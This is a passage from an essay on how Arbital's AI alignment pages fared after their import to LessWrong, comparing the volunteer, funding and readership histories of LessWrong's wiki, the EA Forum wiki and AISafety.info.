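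Readers reported several faults. The link to "Pivotal Act" was broken, and the team fixed it. All the links in the email version were broken. On the category theory page, a reader noticed that plural words were missing their final "s" and guessed that the import had dropped it after each link. The reader left a comment about it, although LessWrong now let people edit a wiki page by triple-clicking the text.

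The list includes "Advanced agent properties" twice, as numbers 13 and 24, with different descriptions. Nobody seems to have noticed the error, and LessWrong's wiki version still had both entries in June 2026.

### Activity since February 2025

After the import, someone made a new wiki page, *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, which reproduces Arbital's old overview of the subject with the teasers, removes some of the duplicates and adds the pages on decision theory. It is useful because the reading list covers only a fraction of the alignment pages. Making it took patience and good judgment, but required no research or changes to Yudkowsky's text.

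"Goodhart's Curse" and "Problem of fully updated deference" had hardly changed and still contained obvious misprints. LessWrong's users had more reason to edit *Corrigibility*, which is unfinished and covers a subject they discuss all the time. In March 2026 its latest edit was a year old. Mateusz Bagiński, who was not one of the three people credited with Arbital's alignment pages, had made it on 23 March 2025, about a month after the import. The Alignment Forum, a sister site, shows the same page, credited to Yudkowsky and So8res (Soares's username). Its copy had no comments but still listed instrumental convergence, one of Arbital's old requisites, as a requirement.

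The text has gaps that any attentive reader could fill. The section headed "Utility indifference" contains a note, "explain utility indifference", which the author must have meant to replace. LessWrong has a page on the subject that an editor could summarize in two sentences. Three other sections, on percentalization, conservative strategies and low impact, begin or end with a remark that they belong under a different subject. Moving them would take a few minutes. The higher bar for strong pages shouldn't have deterred anyone, since the team had specifically asked for help with incomplete ones.

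People were also still interested in corrigibility. Below the text, LessWrong automatically lists posts that users have filed under the term, and at least thirteen date from July 2025 to March 2026. Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI's single goal, published *Serious Flaws in CAST* about his own proposal in November 2025, and it drew 108 points. A few weeks later, Jeremy Gillen disputed a popular argument that a roughly corrigible AI will tend to become more so, and his post got 37 comments. In March 2026, Zack M. Davis wrote about how corrigibility features in Anthropic's document describing how its AI model Claude should behave.

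Each of these writers knew enough to improve the page, but all of them wrote posts under their own names, where readers could vote and reply within hours. Three pages are too few to represent the whole import, and a less prominent page may have found a devoted editor. Still, this was a likely page for new writers to take up. Its text still lists utility indifference and interruptibility as areas of current research and omits Harms's proposal, which appears only in the list of posts further down.

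## Three other wikis run on different terms

Arbital had few readers, paid its volunteers nothing and gave them little credit. Because it had all these problems at once, its history can't show which did the most damage. Three other wikis drew on many of the same people, and each avoided at least one of these problems. LessWrong's wiki was part of an active forum. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki had a paid lead editor. AISafety.info, which answers questions about the risks of AI, paid small teams of writers and took help from volunteers.

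### LessWrong's wiki before 2025

LessWrong added a wiki in 2009, the year the forum opened. It ran on separate software, so editors needed a second account, and anyone who mentioned a wiki page in a post had to add the link by hand.

Its users worried about incentives from the start. Under the announcement, a reader argued that many people could do more good on the wiki than by writing posts and comments, and asked how to encourage them. The reader suggested that editors describe their additions in a comment, so that others could reward them with karma. Someone also noted that commenting was more fun because it was social, and that the karma helped. The commenter took this as weak evidence that everybody would want a good wiki but too few people would work on it, then added, "Then again, Wikipedia exists." Yuan made much the same complaint about Arbital nine years later.

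Another commenter compared LessWrong's posts to journal articles and thought the wiki should be the textbook. Someone else preferred better scholarship in the posts, including review articles and tutorials.

When LessWrong's team retired the old wiki in September 2020, it moved 573 pages with 266,000 words to the main site. The forum's members had written those pages over eleven years, and Yudkowsky wrote about as many words for Arbital on his own. The old wiki still got about 2,000 page views a day, which was a lot by Arbital's standards, but the team thought it had far too little activity.

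The team had meanwhile started a different kind of wiki. In July 2020, in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, it asked volunteers to label the forum's posts by subject. Each tag took a few seconds, and a progress bar showed everyone how many of the posts with more than 25 karma had been tagged. On 22 August the team announced that the bar had reached 100 percent, though this figure may cover fewer posts, because the team had been leaning toward raising the threshold to 35 or 40 karma.

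Each tag also had a page with room for text, so the team could combine the tags with the old wiki. According to Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, 76 old pages became new tags and 111 merged with existing tags. The rest, about two thirds of the total, became pages that users couldn't attach to posts.

Pairing pages with posts made a page useful before anyone had written much on it, because the page listed posts about its concept. The list grew whenever somebody tagged another post. On Arbital, a stub was of little use to readers until someone expanded it.

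The change also made the text less important, because someone who comes for a list of posts has less need of an essay above it. During the import, a user complained that merging had hidden the more detailed parts of some old pages, such as a discussion of manipulative technology under "Dark Arts". The user thought such material didn't belong in a tag description. A member of the team answered that long text was welcome, since the site could fold it behind a "Read More" button, and that most of the missing passages were waiting for someone to merge them.

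The team later gave editors the credit that users had asked for in 2009. Readers could vote on each edit, and the votes counted toward the editor's karma. Every page listed its contributors, and hovering over a name highlighted the passages that person had written. One user voted on two months' worth of edits, and another enjoyed upvoting an edit from twelve years earlier. By 2025 the team had decided that the votes hadn't worked as an incentive, as it admitted in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

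It didn't explain why. One likely reason is that few people look at edits, whereas everyone who visits the forum sees new posts. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, described a similar problem in a remark quoted in *Proposal*, a note on the writer Gwern's website about combining forums with wikis. He wrote that LessWrong had never really let people make personal wiki pages, mostly because readers would have no place to find them. Listing the pages on a user's profile didn't seem to him likely to draw much attention to them.

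Young argued for changes in *Improving the LessWrong Wiki*, a page on the wiki itself that was last updated in October 2022, and invited people who disagreed to edit it. He wanted an easier way to start a page and a score on each page showing what readers thought of it. Pages got scores in 2025.

LessWrong's experience makes it less likely that Arbital failed only because it lacked a forum or points for editors. It also suggests that the size of the job matters, since volunteers finished the tagging quickly but had contributed little to the old wiki for years.

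### The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main forum, had already tried a small encyclopedia called EA Concepts. It dropped the project, mostly because keeping the list of concepts even close to complete took too much work.

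In 2021 it tried again on the Forum itself, using software it shared with LessWrong. Gertler (2021), in *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, expected the location to solve the shortage of volunteers, because hundreds of people visited the Forum every day and the site would prompt them to contribute. He also mentioned that the Forum ranked well in search engines and had professional developers.

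The lead editor was Pablo Stafforini, who had been editing Wikipedia for 17 years. He had first spent a few months writing about effective altruism on Wikipedia and was disappointed with the results. He knew that specialist wikis usually fail, so he treated his first grant as a cheap experiment. He started with about 150 one-sentence pages and expanded them later. Unlike Yudkowsky, who hadn't enjoyed working this way, Stafforini liked the work more than he had expected, and he produced more than he had promised.

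An anonymous commenter on the plan doubted that the wiki would last. The commenter's former employer had an internal wiki that was extremely valuable but extremely hard to keep up to date. It stayed useful only when the company made upkeep part of people's jobs. The commenter argued that more pages go stale as a wiki grows.

EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists a six-month grant of $34,200 for Stafforini and an assistant. With an earlier grant of $17,000, the EA Wiki had received $51,200 by the end of that year, when Nuño Sempere evaluated it. Stafforini and Max Daniel of the Fund commissioned the review and read it before publication. Sempere's *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (2021) quotes Daniel's main worry about the grant, that most such projects fail. Daniel's examples included Arbital and LessWrong's old wiki, though he said some might be "ambiguous successes".

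In September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, 32,000 came from EA Concepts, and volunteers had contributed 18,000, or 16 percent. Stafforini's published words cost about 79 cents each, which Sempere thought was inexpensive for specialized writing, especially since Stafforini had many more words in unpublished notes. At that rate, Yudkowsky's writing would have cost Arbital about $200,000. This is only a rough guide, because most of the EA pages were very short.

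The wiki had few readers, even though it was part of the Forum. In the year to October 2021 it had 68,627 page views, or about 190 a day. One longtime Forum user who commented on the evaluation had only just found the wiki section. The user came to the Forum to read or write posts and did not use the wiki for either.

Sempere compared the time people spent reading the wiki with the time Stafforini spent writing it. A member of the Centre's staff put the reading at 1,800 hours for the year. Sempere estimated 1,016 hours from the page views and an average visit of 77 seconds, but multiplying those figures gives about 1,470. Stafforini was working between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year, so each hour of his work produced roughly one hour of reading. Sempere counted this against the wiki because he assumed that most readers were less experienced than Stafforini and that their time was worth less.

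Reading time may understate a wiki's value, however. Sempere himself pointed out that a search engine saves people a great deal of time although they spend very little time on it. A commenter said they might spend 20 seconds on a wiki page and then ten minutes on a post it listed. Other readers had told Stafforini that they mostly valued the lists of posts, which raised the question of whether the wiki needed paid writers.

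### What a month of prizes achieved

The Centre tried to bring in more editors with a month-long drive in April 2021. In *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun*, Gertler (2021) admitted that a very small number of people were doing most of the work. He promised at least a dozen prizes of $100 or more and a public list of everyone who helped. People tagged posts quickly, and Gertler reported that a list of popular untagged posts had shrunk by at least 80 percent.

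They wrote much less. Sempere counted the wiki edits of about 140 people connected with the festival and found that only 36 had made any.

| Editor | Wiki edits |
|---|---|
| Pablo Stafforini | 2,142 |
| Michael Aird, a researcher | 734 |
| The 34 others who made at least one edit | 299 |
| The remaining participants, about 106 people | 0 |

Stafforini and Aird made about 90% of the edits. Sempere concluded that the festival had mostly failed to produce long-term editors. He also questioned whether the wiki gave newcomers anything special to do, since they could have written posts and comments instead, with similar benefits.

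During the festival, a user asked for a way to upvote edits, then said they should probably just message Stafforini, since he had made so many of the edits they admired. The Forum did add votes on edits. Stafforini had expected them to increase participation and was somewhat surprised when they didn't seem to. Two sites tried this reward, and neither team thought it had worked. The reward system Arbital lacked might have been better designed, but these results make it harder to believe that points alone would have saved the site.

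Although Stafforini was paid, his working week fell from 35 hours to 20 in the months before the evaluation. Sempere attributed this to trouble with motivation, perhaps burnout, and perhaps a feeling that people didn't appreciate the wiki.

Sempere still thought the wiki was probably worth funding, because its value depended on future growth and one year was too short to judge it. He doubted it was the most ambitious thing Stafforini could be doing.

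### After Stafforini

It is unclear when Stafforini's paid work ended, but a few pages show a break in the spring of 2022. He edited one EA Forum Wiki page seven times between 27 March and 10 May 2022. The next edit came 19 months later, when Ryan Carey added a few words. As of March 2026, the latest edit to the wiki's *Wikis* page, which covers projects of this kind, was one Stafforini made in April 2022. In February 2026, the wiki's *LessWrong* entry still gave the organization's funding "as of July 2022".

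Three pages are too few to show what happened to the whole wiki, and volunteers may have kept up others. But they fit the anonymous commenter's prediction. Readers may have stayed anyway. When Stafforini cut back his work in 2021 while waiting for his grant, page views hardly changed. A wiki can apparently keep its readers for some time after it loses its main writer, so steady traffic wouldn't have shown that anyone was maintaining it.

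This case is some evidence against the proposal that Arbital should have paid for its first good pages and let volunteers follow, because paying Stafforini produced pages but attracted few volunteers. It isn't a fair test, though. Stafforini wrote mostly short entries, while the proposal was to pay for excellent explanations of popular subjects. A full-time editor may also have discouraged others, who could reasonably assume he would get to a page before they did.

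### AISafety.info: answers to readers' questions

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info under the name Stampy. The site answers questions about the danger that AI might cause a global catastrophe. Readers don't need to learn anyone's private vocabulary, and each answer is useful on its own, so the site avoids two of the difficulties that put writers off Arbital's long sequences.

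Writers draft and revise each answer in a Google document. A reader who finds a mistake can click an edit button to open the document and leave a comment or suggested change. The team decides what to do with it. According to aisafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, Steven Kaas led the writers and Miles was to oversee quality control. For unusual questions, the team was building a chatbot that searched the research literature and cited its sources.

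Most of the organized writing took place during "distillation fellowships", in which a paid team of five to ten people worked remotely for about three months to improve the answers. The team also ran weekend events where anyone could write, and participants could go on to become fellows. Arbital had no similar way for new writers to move into paid work.

By the autumn of 2023 the site had about 300 answers and hundreds of drafts. It had received about $100,000 for fellowships, or roughly $330 per published answer, not counting drafts or volunteers' work. Kaas reported 15,000 visitors in 30 days, before the team had done much to promote the site. That is about 500 a day, well above Arbital's peak. Kaas warned that the figure was a weak guide to the longer term.

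Stampy's AI Safety Info later ran short of money. Its undated appeal for donations, *Keep Stampy Alive*, was still online in May 2026. "Stampy is about to die," the team wrote. It had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with a "skeleton crew". It wanted $40,000, enough for three or four months at its usual rate of spending, and had raised $395. The team was committed to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. With more money it also hoped to make short videos, translate articles, run events and, last on its list, produce more articles.

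It is unclear whether the site has found other funding since, or how many volunteers still write for it. The appeal suggests that the articles depended on paid staff even after the site had attracted readers. This also makes it less likely that Arbital would have become self-sustaining just by breaking its explanations into smaller pieces. Small pieces probably make writing easier to organize, since AISafety.info published hundreds of answers on a modest budget.

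### Four questions about each wiki

| | LessWrong's wiki before 2025 | EA Forum wiki | AISafety.info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Forum users and LessWrong staff. Their shares are unknown | Stafforini, one prolific volunteer and a few occasional ones | Five to ten paid fellows at a time, and volunteers |
| What did they get for it? | No points at first, later karma for edits | Pay for Stafforini and an assistant, prizes for one month, votes on edits | Pay for the fellows. Rewards for volunteers are unknown |
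| Who read it? | About 2,000 page views a day in 2020. Who the readers were is unknown | About 190 page views a day in 2020–21, probably from less experienced users | About 500 visitors a day in 2023. Later figures are unknown |
| Did writing go on after the founding push? | Yes, but the amount is unknown | Hardly at all on three pages. The rest is unknown | Probably much less. The present rate is unknown |

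LessWrong's old wiki had about ten times as many page views as the EA wiki, but the EA wiki gained text faster while Stafforini was working on it. More readers might have helped Arbital, but LessWrong's wiki didn't attract enough volunteers with 2,000 page views a day. Wikipedia has so many more readers that the same small proportion willing to edit can keep it going.

All three sites were also easier to contribute to than Arbital was in its early years. LessWrong and the EA Forum let ordinary users edit pages, and AISafety.info let anyone suggest a change. Arbital's waiting list and approval system likely discouraged contributors, but removing them would probably not have been enough.

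But the three cases aren't independent. People interested in AI risk and effective altruism are a fairly small group, and many of them read the same forums. AISafety.info and LessWrong's wiki competed for the same people's time, both with each other and with the posts those people could write under their own names. Each wiki might have done better without the others. This group may also simply have few people who enjoy maintaining reference pages, in which case we could learn little from any of the three wikis about how Arbital would have done with a wider public.
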